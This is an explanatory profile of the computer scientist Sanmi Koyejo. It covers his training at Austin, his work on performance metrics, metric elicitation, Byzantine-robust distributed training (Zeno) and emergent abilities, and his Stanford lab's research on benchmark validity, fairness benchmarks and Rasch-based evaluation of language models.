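# Sanmi Koyejo: education, academic career and the Stanford Trustworthy AI Research lab

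## Education in Texas and postdoctoral research at Stanford

Sanmi (Oluwasanmi) Koyejo is a computer scientist who works on machine learning and how to measure whether it works. He took his first degree at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, which described him in January 2025 as an assistant professor of computer science at Stanford University (NJIT, 2025). His lab there is Stanford Trustworthy AI Research (STAIR). He has repeatedly studied how the choice of a score changes a researcher's conclusions, from his early theory to his later work on testing language models.

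### Classifiers and their scores

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes, such as "disease" and "no disease". A sick patient is a true positive (TP) if the classifier flags them and a false negative (FN) if it does not. A healthy patient is a false positive (FP) if flagged and a true negative (TN) otherwise. The confusion matrix is a table of the number of cases in each of these four groups, and a performance metric is a formula that turns those counts into a single score.

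The choice of formula matters most when one class is rare. Suppose that 10 patients in 1,000 have a disease. A program that answers "no disease" every time is right 990 times, so its accuracy, the share of right answers, is 99%. Another program finds 8 of the 10 sick patients and raises 12 false alarms. Its accuracy is only 98.6%, though it is the one a doctor could use. The F1 score leaves out the true negatives and reverses the ranking:

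F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

The program that never flags anyone scores 0, and the useful one scores 16/30, or about 0.53.

### Degrees

NJIT lists Koyejo in its class of 2005, and he told The Africa I Know, an organisation that promotes science education among Africans, that his degree there was in electrical engineering. He went on to the University of Texas at Austin for a master's degree and a doctorate in the same subject.

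He began in wireless communications, and his 2007 student-conference paper is about the capacity of cellular networks. He took his first machine learning courses to build better cognitive radios, which adapt their transmissions to the available frequencies nearby. He and his first doctoral adviser later decided they were a poor match, and after leaving that lab he switched entirely to machine learning. "I would not have picked machine learning if I had not failed," he said in the interview.

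His new adviser was Joydeep Ghosh, who, according to his *Curriculum Vitae*, has held the Schlumberger Centennial Chair in Electrical Engineering at Austin since 2006. The two were publishing together by 2009. Koyejo's *Publications* page at Stanford dates his thesis to 2013.

### The thesis: moving a belief as little as possible

In *Constrained relative entropy minimization with applications to multitask learning*, the thesis, Koyejo worked on a general way of revising a belief. A researcher starts with a prior distribution p, which assigns a probability to each possible answer z, and with a constraint that the revised distribution q has to meet. Many distributions may meet it. The method picks the one closest to p:

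minimise KL(q ‖ p) = E_q[log q(z) − log p(z)], subject to E_q[β(z)] ∈ C

KL is the relative entropy, which measures how far q is from p. E_q is the average under q, β(z) is some feature of the answer, and C is the set of values that the feature's average may take.

For example, the prior for a die gives each face a probability of one sixth, for an average roll of 3.5. Someone then reports that the average is really 4.5. Countless distributions fit this report, including one with only fours and fives, half the time each, but nothing in the report rules out a one. The distribution closest to the prior gives every face some probability, from about 5% for the one to about 35% for the six, and each face is about 1.45 times as likely as the face below it. The general form of the solution is the prior multiplied by an exponential factor, as it is here.

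Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for learning from data, is a special case in which the constraint is that the observed data occurred with certainty. Koyejo's framework lets a researcher add knowledge that the data do not supply. The method finds the ordinary Bayesian answer, then looks for the nearest distribution that also satisfies the extra constraint.

An earlier solution by Altun and Smola required C to be convex, meaning that any mixture of two values in C must also lie in C. Koyejo and Ghosh removed this requirement by splitting the problem in two, as they explain in *Constrained Bayesian Inference for Low Rank Multitask Learning* (2013). They proved that the solution keeps its exponential form whatever the shape of C, so only the parameters of that form need to be found, which can be done by ordinary optimisation.

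They wanted this freedom for multitask learning, which fits many related prediction problems together. Each task has a column of weights, one per measurement, and the columns together form a matrix. With few examples per task, fitting each column separately mostly fits noise. If the tasks are related, though, each column should be a blend of a few shared patterns, so the matrix should have low rank. An example from one task then helps estimate patterns that other tasks share. The set of low-rank matrices is not convex, because the average of two rank-one matrices usually has rank two.

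### Brain images and a student prize

Koyejo and Ghosh tested the method on data from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. They had 479 images from 26 mental tasks and wanted to tell from an image which task the person had been doing. Each image had 174,264 measurements, so the model had more than 4.5 million weights, far too many to learn from 479 images without outside knowledge. Besides the preference for low rank, they built in the assumption that neighbouring points in the brain behave alike, and they had the model learn which tasks resemble one another.

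The rank limit was awkward to optimise, so Koyejo and Ghosh replaced it with a limit on the nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values, which tends to produce low-rank solutions. Because the new limit is convex, the experiments did not need the non-convex constraints that the theorem allows, at least for the weights.

Their model named the right task for 51.2% of images, compared with about 4% for random guessing among 26 tasks. The best standard method, a least-squares support vector machine, reached 47.2%, and an ordinary support vector machine reached 46.3%. The four-point lead is modest, since the scores of the top two methods varied by about that much across the five splits of the data. The comparison with stripped-down versions of the model is more informative. The model scored 47.6% without the nuclear-norm limit, but only 23.4% with the limit and without the learned similarities,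 so low rank did not help by itself. On simulated data with 50 examples, 200 measurements and 10 tasks built from two shared patterns, the full model explained about 30% of the variance and standard ridge regression about 22%.

In the thesis Koyejo carried the approach further, to ranking genes by their likely connection with a disease.

The brain-imaging paper won the best student paper award, not the best paper award, at the 2013 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI). WNCG (2013), the university's wireless research group, announced it that November as the "Amazon Best Student Paper Award" and named Ghosh as Koyejo's adviser. UT ECE, his department at Austin, used the same title, while Koyejo lists it as "Outstanding student paper award" in his own publication list. Before the meeting, UAI (2013) had advertised a best paper award from Microsoft and a student award from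 Facebook. Amazon seems to have taken over the student award, since the conference programme, *Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence* (2013), lists Amazon among the sponsors but not Facebook. Koyejo and Ghosh's paper was one of 26 chosen for talks from 233 submissions.

### Postdoctoral years

Koyejo then spent three years as an engineering research associate in Stanford's psychology department. He gave no dates in the interview, but his 2013 UAI paper lists an Austin address and his main 2014 paper lists a Stanford one, which places the three years in the mid-2010s. A biography from the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign, his next employer, names Russell Poldrack and Pradeep Ravikumar as his main collaborators in this period.

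Poldrack, a neuroscientist, had already supplied the images for the UAI paper. Koyejo's methods suited his field, where data were scarce. Brain scans are expensive, so studies are small, yet each scan contains a huge number of measurements, many of them nearly identical to their neighbours. A flexible method will always find patterns in such data, most of them accidental. Part of the remedy is to look only for simple patterns. The ML Anthology's *Koyejo, Oluwasanmi* page lists a 2016 paper by Asteris, Kyrillidis, Koyejo and Poldrack on sparse canonical correlation analysis, a technique that searches two sets of measurements, such as brain scans and behavioural tests, for combinations that rise and fall together. "Sparse" means that each combination may use only a few measurements, which also makes it easier to interpret. Koyejo also joined Poldrack's MyConnectome project, a long-term study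 of one person's brain, behaviour and physiology.

Ravikumar was still in Austin, and Koyejo is an alumnus of his research group there, the SML Group. Their work together returned to performance metrics and had little to do with the brain.

### The best cut-off depends on the metric

Many classifiers estimate the probability that a case is positive, then flag the case if the probability exceeds a cut-off, by convention one half. One half is the right choice for accuracy, but other metrics can require a different cut-off. Koyejo, Natarajan, Ravikumar and Inderjit Dhillon, also of Austin, worked out the best rule for a much larger family of metrics in *Consistent Binary Classification with Generalized Performance Metrics*, a 2014 paper for the NIPS conference (now NeurIPS).

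The family contains every metric that is one weighted sum of the four confusion-matrix entries divided by another. Accuracy and F1 both belong to it. The entries are not independent of one another. The share of positive cases in the population is fixed, so once one knows the share of true positives and the share of cases that the classifier flags, the other entries follow. Every metric in the family therefore comes down to

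(c0 + c1·TP + c2·F) / (d0 + d1·TP + d2·F)

where TP and F are those two shares and the c's and d's are constants that define the metric.

Now consider whether to flag one more small group of cases, each with probability η of being positive. Flagging them adds to the top of the fraction in proportion to c1·η + c2, and to the bottom in proportion to d1·η + d2. A fraction goes up when the ratio of the two additions is greater than the fraction's present value. At the best reachable score, M, the groups still worth flagging are those for which η exceeds

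(d2·M − c2) / (c1 − d1·M)

This is the theorem's cut-off. (If c1 − d1·M is negative the rule flips, and the classifier should flag the cases below the cut-off.)

For F1, the constants reduce the formula to M/2, so if the best achievable F1 is 0.6, the best cut-off is 0.3, not 0.5. For example, if a population has 100 positive cases and a classifier flags 100 cases, 60 of them correctly, its F1 is 120/200, or 0.6. If it flags ten more cases, each with a 40% chance of being positive, four of them will be positive on average. F1 then rises to 128/210, about 0.61, even though most of the new flags are wrong. If each had only a 20% chance of being positive, F1 would fall to 124/210, about 0.59.

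| Metric | Best cut-off on the probability |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1/2 |
| F1 | M/2 |
| Jaccard coefficient, TP / (TP + FP + FN) | M/(1 + M) |
| Precision, the share of flags that are correct | M |
| Recall, the share of positive cases found | 0 |
| Average of recall and the true negative rate | the share of positives in the population |

The entry for recall shows that a classifier can get a perfect score and still be useless, because a cut-off of zero flags everybody.

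For F1 and several other metrics, the cut-off depends on M, the best reachable score, which nobody knows in advance. Koyejo and colleagues got round this problem by splitting the training data. Their simpler method estimates the probabilities on one part, then tries different cut-offs on the other and keeps the one with the highest score. Their alternative builds the cut-off into training by changing how heavily misses and false alarms count, and searches over those weights instead.

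They proved both methods consistent, meaning that as the data grow, the chance that a method's score is within any given distance of the best possible score tends to one. The proof for the simpler method assumes that the estimated probabilities converge to the true ones, which will not happen if the model is too crude for its data. Consistency also does not show how much data is enough, and Koyejo and colleagues left the speed of convergence as an open question.

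On an artificial problem small enough to check all 1,024 possible classifiers, the best one matched the formula. Results on real data were mixed. The simpler method raised the average F1 from 0.48 to 0.57 on handwritten letters and from 0.40 to 0.69 on photographs of scenes, but made almost no difference on a set of web pages. On Reuters news articles, the ordinary cut-off of one half did about as well, and slightly better (0.515 against 0.498) when the average included the rarest topics. The formula partly explains this result, which Koyejo and colleagues called surprising. F1 was about 0.97 on the most common topics, so the formula's cut-off, half of F1, was very close to one half. The rarest topics probably had too few positive cases for choosing a good cut-off.

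Koyejo and colleagues acknowledged that the half-of-F1 rule was not new. Others had also found the best cut-offs for some other metrics one at a time. Koyejo and colleagues contributed a single formula for the family of metrics, along with practical methods. In comments that NIPS published, one reviewer credited the work with "a unified theory and a solid framework". Narasimhan and colleagues reached a similar result in the same year, and *Binary Classification with Karmic, Threshold-Quasi-Concave Metrics* (2018) cites the two papers side by side. In 2015, Koyejo, Natarajan, Ravikumar and Dhillon turned to problems where one case can have several labels.

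Koyejo told The Africa I Know that "these results were surprising at the time but may seem obvious in retrospect." He added that the results later made some of his early methods for metric elicitation more efficient. Metric elicitation finds the metric a person has in mind by asking them to compare classifiers.

A 2016 NIPS paper with Been Kim and Rajiv Khanna, *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize!*, addressed how to give people an accurate picture of a large dataset. Showing them a few typical examples is common, but it can leave the impression that everything else looks the same. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo proposed also showing "criticisms", which are cases that the typical examples represent badly.

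## Faculty years at the University of Illinois

Koyejo accepted a post at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign more than a year before he was due to start. WNCG's *Alum Sanmi Koyejo Accepts Faculty Position* (2015), published that July, gave his title as assistant professor of computer science and his start date as fall 2016. *CS @ ILLINOIS Welcomes Ten New Faculty* (Schmitt, 2016) omits him from the department's arrivals for that academic year, so the 2016 date rests on WNCG's announcement.

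Illinois still called Koyejo an assistant professor in February 2021, when *Koyejo Wins Prestigious Sloan Research Fellowship* (Schmitt, 2021) reported the award. After moving to Stanford, he was an adjunct associate professor at Illinois, which suggests he was promoted after that report. An undated directory page of Illinois's Grainger College of Engineering lists him as an adjunct professor who taught courses on machine learning and probabilistic graphical models, which are networks of uncertain quantities with links between those that depend directly on one another.

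### Finding the metric an expert has in mind

Koyejo's 2014 work on cut-offs shows engineers how to get the best score on a chosen metric, but it does not help them choose the metric. A doctor may feel that missing a cancer is much worse than raising a false alarm, but few doctors could say how many times worse it is.

*Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* (2018) proposed an easier question, asking which of two classifiers a person prefers. Koyejo's co-authors were Gaurush Hiranandani, Shant Boodaghians and Ruta Mehta, all at Illinois. The paper appeared in 2019 at AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics.

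In the simplest case the doctor's metric is a weighted sum,

a·TP + b·TN

where TP and TN are the shares of all patients who are true positives and true negatives. As in the 2014 work, these two shares determine the other two entries of the confusion matrix, so misses and false alarms need no weights of their own. Only the ratio of a to b affects which classifier wins, so a single number describes the metric. Hiranandani and colleagues used an angle θ, with a = cos θ and b = sin θ. At 45 degrees the two kinds of right answer count equally and the metric amounts to accuracy. A doctor for whom one detected cancer is worth four correct all-clears has an angle of about 14 degrees.

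Each angle has a best classifier, which flags every patient whose probability of disease is at least b/(a + b). This cut-off is 0.2 for the doctor at 14 degrees and 0.5 for a doctor at 45 degrees. Hiranandani and colleagues proved that, as the angle increases from 0 to 90 degrees, the first doctor's score for the best classifier at each angle rises until it reaches her own angle, then falls. Because there is only one peak, comparing classifiers can progressively narrow down her angle.

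In the first round, the program builds the classifiers for 0, 22.5, 45, 67.5 and 90 degrees, and the doctor compares each with the next, making four comparisons. She prefers 67.5 to 90, 45 to 67.5, and 22.5 to 45. Her peak must therefore lie below 45 degrees, so the program drops the upper half of the range and divides the lower half in the same way. After seven rounds, or 28 comparisons, the range is about 0.7 of a degree, and each further halving takes four more comparisons. Hiranandani and colleagues proved that no method based on such comparisons can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor.

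For a metric such as F1, which divides one weighted sum by another, the program needs two searches, one for the classifier the expert likes most and another for the classifier she likes least. Each search leaves one constant unknown. The program then tries different values for these constants until the two results describe the same metric, without asking the expert any more questions.

The guarantee depends on several assumptions. The expert's preferences must depend only on the confusion matrix, which excludes a doctor who also cares whether she can understand the classifier. The expert's score must rise with both true positives and true negatives. If it falls with both, one extra comparison reveals this. No sizeable group of patients can share exactly the same probability of disease, and the estimated probabilities must approach the true ones as the data grow.

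The method also tolerates wrong answers from the expert when two classifiers differ by less than a small amount on her own metric. The resulting error in the weights grows with the square root of that amount, so an expert who can detect differences a quarter as large halves this part of the error. The guarantee does not cover wrong answers when the difference is larger, and one in the first round could make the method discard the half of the range that contains her metric.

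No human expert took part in the experiments. A program played the expert and answered according to a hidden metric. On artificial data, the search recovered all eight hidden metrics almost exactly. Real data were harder. Hiranandani and colleagues tried 28 hidden metrics on two datasets, one called MAGIC with 19,020 cases and one on breast cancer with 569, and counted how often the search missed the true angle by more than a set tolerance:

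| Tolerance | Missed, MAGIC | Missed, breast cancer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 radians (1.1 degrees) | 57% | 79% |
| 0.05 radians (2.9 degrees) | 14% | 43% |
| 0.11 radians (6.3 degrees) | 0% | 7% |

With a different setting for the model that estimated the probabilities, the misses at the widest tolerance were 7% and 43%. More questions would not have fixed this, because a finite dataset allows only a limited number of distinct confusion matrices, and the search got stuck at the closest one available.

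### Adding fairness to the metric

A hospital may also care whether a classifier's mistakes fall more heavily on one group of patients than another. Researchers have proposed many formulas for this kind of fairness, and common ones can contradict each other. In *Fair Performance Metric Elicitation*, published at NeurIPS in 2020, Hiranandani, Narasimhan and Koyejo used an expert's comparisons to choose the fairness formula too. Harikrishna Narasimhan was at Google Research, and Koyejo listed Google Research's Accra office as well as Illinois.

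The hidden metric is now a cost, so lower is better. With two classes and two groups it is

(1 − λ)·(a1·r1 + a2·r2) + λ·(b1·|gap in r1| + b2·|gap in r2|)

where r1 and r2 are the overall rates of the two kinds of error, and each gap is the difference between the groups' rates. The a's and b's are weights, and λ sets how much fairness counts against overall performance.

The difficulty is that a gap adds to the cost whichever group it harms. The metric is therefore no longer a plain weighted sum, and the earlier search does not work on it directly. Hiranandani and colleagues got round this by choosing their questions carefully:

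1. They compare classifiers that have the same error rates in both groups. The gaps vanish, so the answers depend only on the a's.
2. They give one group a classifier that returns the same answer for everybody. Its error rates are 0 and 1, so the program knows which group has the higher rate of each error, and the answers reveal the b's.
3. With those weights known, one more halving search finds λ.

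The method also handles more classes and groups, and the number of questions grows in proportion to the number of unknown weights. This is efficient in theory, but at the tolerance used in the experiments, the paper's formula still gives roughly 550 comparisons for two classes and two groups, and roughly 6,000 for three of each. A doctor will not answer 6,000 questions, though a simulated expert can. Hiranandani and colleagues suggested A/B testing as an alternative, in which a company shows two classifiers to different users and judges between them by how the users behave. Each comparison would then require its own experiment.

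In simulations on four real datasets, with 100 classifiers for each, the recovered metrics ranked the classifiers almost exactly as the hidden metrics did, and matched those rankings more closely than standard metrics such as accuracy. The elicitation work later became a thesis, *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and its Applications* (2022).

### Zeno: training with machines that may be faulty

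Koyejo also worked with Cong Xie and Indranil Gupta, of the same department, to design a score for deciding which computers to trust while training a model.

Engineers often split a model's training across many machines, called workers. Each worker processes a few examples and computes an update, a list of numbers to subtract from the model's parameters. A server averages the updates, changes the model and sends out the new version. A single bad update, whether from faulty memory, corrupted data or an attacker, can distort the average. If six workers send +1 for some parameter and a seventh sends −20, the average is −2 and the parameter moves the wrong way.

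Many earlier defences looked for updates that differed from the rest, which works only if most workers are honest. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Zeno*, had the server try out each update on data instead. They presented this method at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2019. The score of an update u is

f(x) − f(x − γu) − ρ‖u‖²

where x is the model's present parameters, γ is the step size, and f is the model's error on a small sample of examples that the server draws. The first two terms give the amount by which the update would reduce the error. The last term, with its small weight ρ, penalises large updates, because a small bad update does less harm.

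Suppose the error is 2.00. An honest update would lower it to 1.95, and a reversed one would raise it to 2.05. If both updates have a squared length of 10 and ρ is 0.0005, the honest one scores 0.045 and the reversed one scores −0.055. The server ranks all the updates, discards a fixed number with the lowest scores and averages the rest. It draws its sample only after the updates arrive, so an attacker cannot tailor an update to the sample.

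Training can in principle succeed with only one honest worker, but the server must discard at least as many updates as there are faulty workers, so it needs an upper limit on their number. It also needs its own trustworthy examples, which must represent the whole task. Xie and colleagues proved that under these conditions training converges as fast as it would without faults, although their bound on the remaining error includes a term that further training does not reduce.

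They tested Zeno on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. In the hardest test, 12 of the 20 workers were faulty and all sent the same reversed update. The server used four pictures to score each update, while each worker used 100 to compute one. Of the four methods tested, only Zeno kept the training from collapsing, though learning was slower than it would have been without faults. With eight faulty workers, even plain averaging did well, because the reversed updates were no larger than the honest ones and the 12 honest workers outweighed them. The eight-worker test is therefore a weak test of any defence.

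Zeno's server has to wait for every worker in each round, so one slow machine delays all the others. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Zeno++*, removed the wait, in work that reached ICML in 2020. An update that arrives alone has no others to compete with, so the server applies a fixed threshold. It computes a reference update v from its own data, rescales the incoming update g to the same length, and accepts it if

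γ⟨v, g⟩ − ρ‖g‖² ≥ −γε

The product ⟨v, g⟩ is large when the two updates point in the same direction, and ε allows some leeway. To save computation, the server recalculates v only occasionally, every ten steps in the experiments.

Xie and colleagues again used CIFAR-10, this time with ten workers, and made up to eight of them hostile. A hostile worker reversed its update and multiplied it by ten. With eight hostile workers, Zeno++ still made progress, while undefended training and Kardam, the only earlier defence for this setting, failed. Kardam blocked every hostile update but also nearly 99% of the honest ones. Zeno++ rejected about half of the honest updates, but the rest were useful, since training only on the server's own 2,500 pictures gave worse results.

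### Awards

Illinois announced three awards for Koyejo in the first half of 2021. One was a Sloan Research Fellowship, which the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation gives to promising early-career researchers. He was one of 128 recipients in the United States and Canada. Schmitt reported in February that Koyejo would use the $75,000 fellowship to make machine learning systems more trustworthy in real-world use.

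In June he received the Skip Ellis Early Career Award from the Computing Research Association's committee on widening participation. The award recognises both research and service to the profession, especially outreach to underrepresented groups. AIhub's *Sanmi Koyejo and Finale Doshi-Velez win Computing Research Association awards* (2021) said his work included robust distributed learning and metric elicitation.

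The third was a CAREER award, the National Science Foundation's grant for early-career faculty. It supports work on probabilistic models for neuroscience, a field he had worked in since his doctorate. In *Koyejo's NSF CAREER Award to Shape Probabilistic Models for Neuroscience* (Illinois CS, 23 June 2021), he said the grant would also support some of his outreach and give research opportunities to underrepresented graduate students.

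By June 2021, Koyejo had also received a Kavli Fellowship and an early career spotlight from the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI). Illinois CS's *Koyejo Honored with 2021 Skip Ellis Early Career Award* (2021) lists both among his earlier awards, without giving years, along with a trainee award from the Organization for Human Brain Mapping.

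## The Stanford Trustworthy AI Research lab

Koyejo returned to Stanford as a faculty member between June 2021 and May 2023. In June 2021, Illinois was still calling him its professor when it announced his awards. In May 2023, *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), described his work as that of Stanford researchers. He went from associate professor at Illinois to assistant professor at Stanford, according to Stanford Medicine's *Sanmi Koyejo*, which also lists a Terman faculty fellowship, a Stanford award for junior faculty. In July 2026, his homepage still listed him as an assistant professor at Stanford and an adjunct at Illinois. He said in a profile for Stanford's engineering school that he moved because the university was among the strongest in machine learning and AI.

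Stanford Trustworthy AI Research (STAIR) has no clear starting date, because it continues Koyejo's Illinois group. Its alumni include Gaurush Hiranandani and Cong Xie, who worked on metric elicitation and Zeno at Illinois. Olawale Salaudeen describes his doctorate as coming from both Illinois and STAIR. Koyejo was using the lab's name by April 2024. In August 2026 its team page listed six postdocs and sixteen PhD students, as well as visitors, master's students and undergraduates.

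The lab's funders include the National Science Foundation, the National Institutes of Health, DARPA (the US defence research agency) and Google. One NSF grant pays for a project to make breast cancer screening more accurate and reduce health gaps between racial and income groups. Participating hospitals do not have to share patient data directly with the lab. Schmidt Sciences' *Sanmi Koyejo* describes a grant for work on scaling laws, the formulas that predict a model's performance from its size and training. Koyejo's project adds factors such as the mix of training data and the use of synthetic data to those formulas, to predict safety as well as performance.

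The lab's stated aim has changed. In April 2024, the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's *Bio* gave it as "the principles and practice of trustworthy machine learning", with applications to neuroscience and healthcare. By March 2026, Stanford University's *Bio* gave it as "measurement-theoretic foundations for trustworthy AI". Measurement theory comes largely from psychology and education, where researchers infer traits they cannot see, such as mathematical ability, from test answers. The lab's research page still uses the old wording and lists no papers after 2020.

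### Emergent abilities and the choice of metric

The paper that made the lab widely known is about language models, which generate text in tokens (words or pieces of words). As these models grow, their average error in predicting the next token falls smoothly, but some abilities did not seem to improve as smoothly. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. If abilities do emerge this way, a larger model might acquire a dangerous skill without warning.

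In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo proposed that many of the sudden jumps came from the performance metric. Suppose a model gets each token of a ten-token answer right with probability p. An exact-match metric gives credit only if all ten are right, so the expected score is p¹⁰. The expected number of wrong tokens is 10(1 − p).

| Chance of getting each token right | Exact-match score | Expected wrong tokens |
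|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

When a model's per-token accuracy rises from 0.5 to 0.9, its error rate falls by four-fifths, but a researcher who looks only at exact matches sees an ability appear from almost nothing. A small test makes this worse, because a model with a true score of 0.001 will get zero on a 100-question test about nine times in ten. The exact-match calculation assumes that tokens are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged that this is false, but the calculation's curves still resemble the published ones.

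They tested the idea on four models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they gave credit only for exact answers, the ability to produce correct four- or five-digit answers appeared suddenly. When they scored the same outputs by how many tokens one would have to change, add or delete to correct them, performance improved smoothly. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance on exact answers.

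Schaeffer and colleagues next examined published results on BIG-Bench, a collection of at least 220 tasks. At most 5 of its 39 preferred metrics showed any sign of emergence. Of the emergent abilities that an earlier researcher had labelled by hand, more than 92% appeared under just two metrics, exact match and a multiple-choice grade that is 1 if the model's top choice is right and 0 otherwise. That figure would be more informative alongside the share of all BIG-Bench results that use those two metrics, since more results of every kind will appear under widely used metrics. A test with Google's LaMDA models is stronger evidence. The researchers replaced the multiple-choice grade with the Brier score, which depends on how much probability the model gives the right answer, and the jumps disappeared.

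Finally, they deliberately produced "emergent" abilities in image models, where nobody had reported any. In one family of networks, accuracy at classifying handwritten characters rose smoothly with network size. When the researchers counted a sequence as correct only if every character in it was classified correctly, a jump appeared.

The paper won an outstanding paper award at NeurIPS in 2023. Its claim is narrower than its title suggests. Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that some of the reported abilities looked like mirages, but said they were not claiming that language models cannot have emergent abilities. They also acknowledged that the best metric depends on what people want, which may have a threshold. A sum with one wrong digit is still wrong, so a jump in exact answers can be a real jump in usefulness.

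*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) is the strongest objection. It compares models by pretraining loss, the error in predicting text during training, instead of by size. On some tasks, performance rose sharply only when the loss fell below a threshold, even under continuous metrics, so a better metric does not remove every jump. Models of different sizes with the same loss did equally well on later tasks, which is evidence against size alone as the cause.

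In a follow-up, *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Koyejo's group conceded that although researchers could predict pretraining loss well, they still had much less success predicting specific abilities. Schaeffer, Koyejo and eight others then studied how failure rates change with repeated attempts in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025). A model's failure rate on any single problem falls exponentially with more attempts, but its failure rate across a whole benchmark falls much more slowly, following a power law, because a few very hard problems dominate the average. AIMS's *Conclusion*, the last chapter of a textbook that Koyejo wrote with his student Sang Truong, connects this result to the theory of exam questions, in that the spread of difficulty in a benchmark determines the shape of the overall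 curve.

### What a score entitles someone to claim

Even with a good metric, people can read too much into a result. If a model solves 15 of 20 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, its accuracy on those problems is 75%. Someone may then claim that it can answer textbook linear algebra questions, or that it reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) sets out a way to tell how much evidence each claim needs. Koyejo and Angelina Wang were the senior authors.

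Their method begins with what the claim is about. Accuracy on textbook questions is a criterion, something a researcher can measure directly. Mathematical reasoning is a construct, an abstract quality that one can only infer. The researcher then asks whether the claim concerns the same thing that the test measured, and whether the argument passes through a construct on the way. The further the claim is from the measurement, the more evidence it needs. Salaudeen and colleagues sorted that evidence into five kinds of validity, a term from psychological testing:

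| Kind of validity | Question for someone who infers reasoning from Olympiad scores |
|---|---|
| Content | Do the problems cover what counts as reasoning? |
| Criterion | Do the scores agree with, or predict, other accepted measures? |
| Construct | Do the problems capture reasoning and nothing else? |
| External | Does the skill carry over to other formats and settings? |
| Consequential | What happens if developers start working towards this test? |

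Under the framework, a flawed benchmark can still be used to support narrower claims. For example, Olympiad scores are weak evidence of human-level reasoning but reasonable evidence of skill at textbook algebra. Benchmarks can also have legal consequences, since Article 51 of the EU's AI Act refers to them in classifying models by systemic risk. But the framework does not quantify how much evidence is enough, and AIMS accepts that no purely statistical procedure can settle whether a benchmark measures what its makers say it does.

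### When equal treatment is the wrong answer

In 2025 work with Wang, Michelle Phan and Daniel Ho, Koyejo also questioned the usual way of measuring fairness. Most fairness benchmarks for language models score a model higher for giving the same answer whichever social group a question mentions, but the right answer sometimes depends on the group. For example, a US clothing shop that bans headwear may refuse to let a job applicant wear a baseball cap, but must reasonably accommodate a hijab.

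In *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025), Wang, Phan and colleagues reviewed 37 existing benchmarks and found that 32 were based on ignoring group differences. They built eight new ones with 2,000 questions each. The right answer distinguishes between two groups in half the questions and treats them alike in the other half. Four of the benchmarks test facts, such as law and employment statistics. The other four depend on stated values, for instance about cultural appropriation.

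Each model gets two scores. Difference awareness is the share of the first 1,000 questions on which the model picks the right group. Contextual awareness is the number of those correct picks divided by the sum of the correct picks and the cases in which the model wrongly distinguished between groups it should have treated alike. A model that picks the right group 800 times and wrongly distinguishes between groups 400 times scores 0.8 on difference awareness and 800/1,200, or about 0.67, on contextual awareness. Random guessing gives one third on both.

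Of ten models tested, Google's Gemma-2 9b and OpenAI's GPT-4o had almost perfect scores of at least 0.95 on popular older fairness benchmarks, but seldom exceeded 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness. Instructions to be unbiased reduced difference awareness in nearly every case, even on factual questions. For example, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would then answer that neither sex was. When told to notice differences more often, models also identified differences where they should not.

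The work won an outstanding paper award at the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). It is most reliable on the factual questions. Wang and colleagues expected people to disagree about the value-based questions and advised against averaging all eight scores. Half of the benchmarks are specific to the United States, and the legal benchmark has only 66 distinct situations, reworded to make 1,000 questions of each type.

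### Measuring ability with fewer questions

An average score also depends on which questions a model is given. Suppose one hospital tests a model on its own patient records and reports 80%, while another tests a different model on its own records and reports 70%. Privacy rules stop them from sharing the records, so nobody can tell whether the second model is worse or the second hospital's cases are harder.

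Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, took a solution from exam design. The team included Koyejo, Percy Liang of Stanford and Bo Li, a co-founder with Koyejo of the company Virtue AI, where Truong began the work as an intern. They used the Rasch model, which separates a test taker's ability θ from a question's difficulty z:

probability of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − z))

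When a model's ability equals a question's difficulty, its chance of answering correctly is 50%. The chance rises to 73% when ability is one unit higher than difficulty, and to 88% when it is two units higher. If the difficulty of each question is known, the abilities of two models can be placed on the same scale even if they answered different questions.

Measuring a question's difficulty takes a lot of work, because many test takers have to answer it first. Truong and colleagues instead trained a program to predict difficulty from the question's text. They called this amortized because the computation used for training is spread over all later questions. On 22 datasets, with 172 language models and 217,268 questions, the predicted difficulties worked about as well as those found in the usual way.

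Truong and colleagues compared the Rasch model with plain averages by scoring a language model on 50 questions and using the result to predict its answers to 50 others. They measured success by the AUC, the chance that a method ranks a question the language model gets right above one it gets wrong. The Rasch model reached 0.78 and the average score 0.5, which is no better than guessing. This comparison favors the Rasch model because an average predicts the same chance of success on every question, so it can't rank them. In a fairer experiment, they tested language models on deliberately easy or hard sets of 100 questions. The Rasch estimates remained consistent with the result on the full dataset, while the averages were often far from it.

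Knowing how difficult each question is also makes a shorter test possible. The information in an answer is p(1 − p), where p is the chance of getting it right, so a question at 50% gives about 25 times as much information as one at 99%. An adaptive test estimates the model's ability after each answer and picks the most informative question next. To reach 95% reliability, it needed 53% fewer questions on average than random selection, and up to 86% fewer. On AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark, 31 questions were enough. However, the 200 test takers were simulated, and real language models may fit the theory less well.

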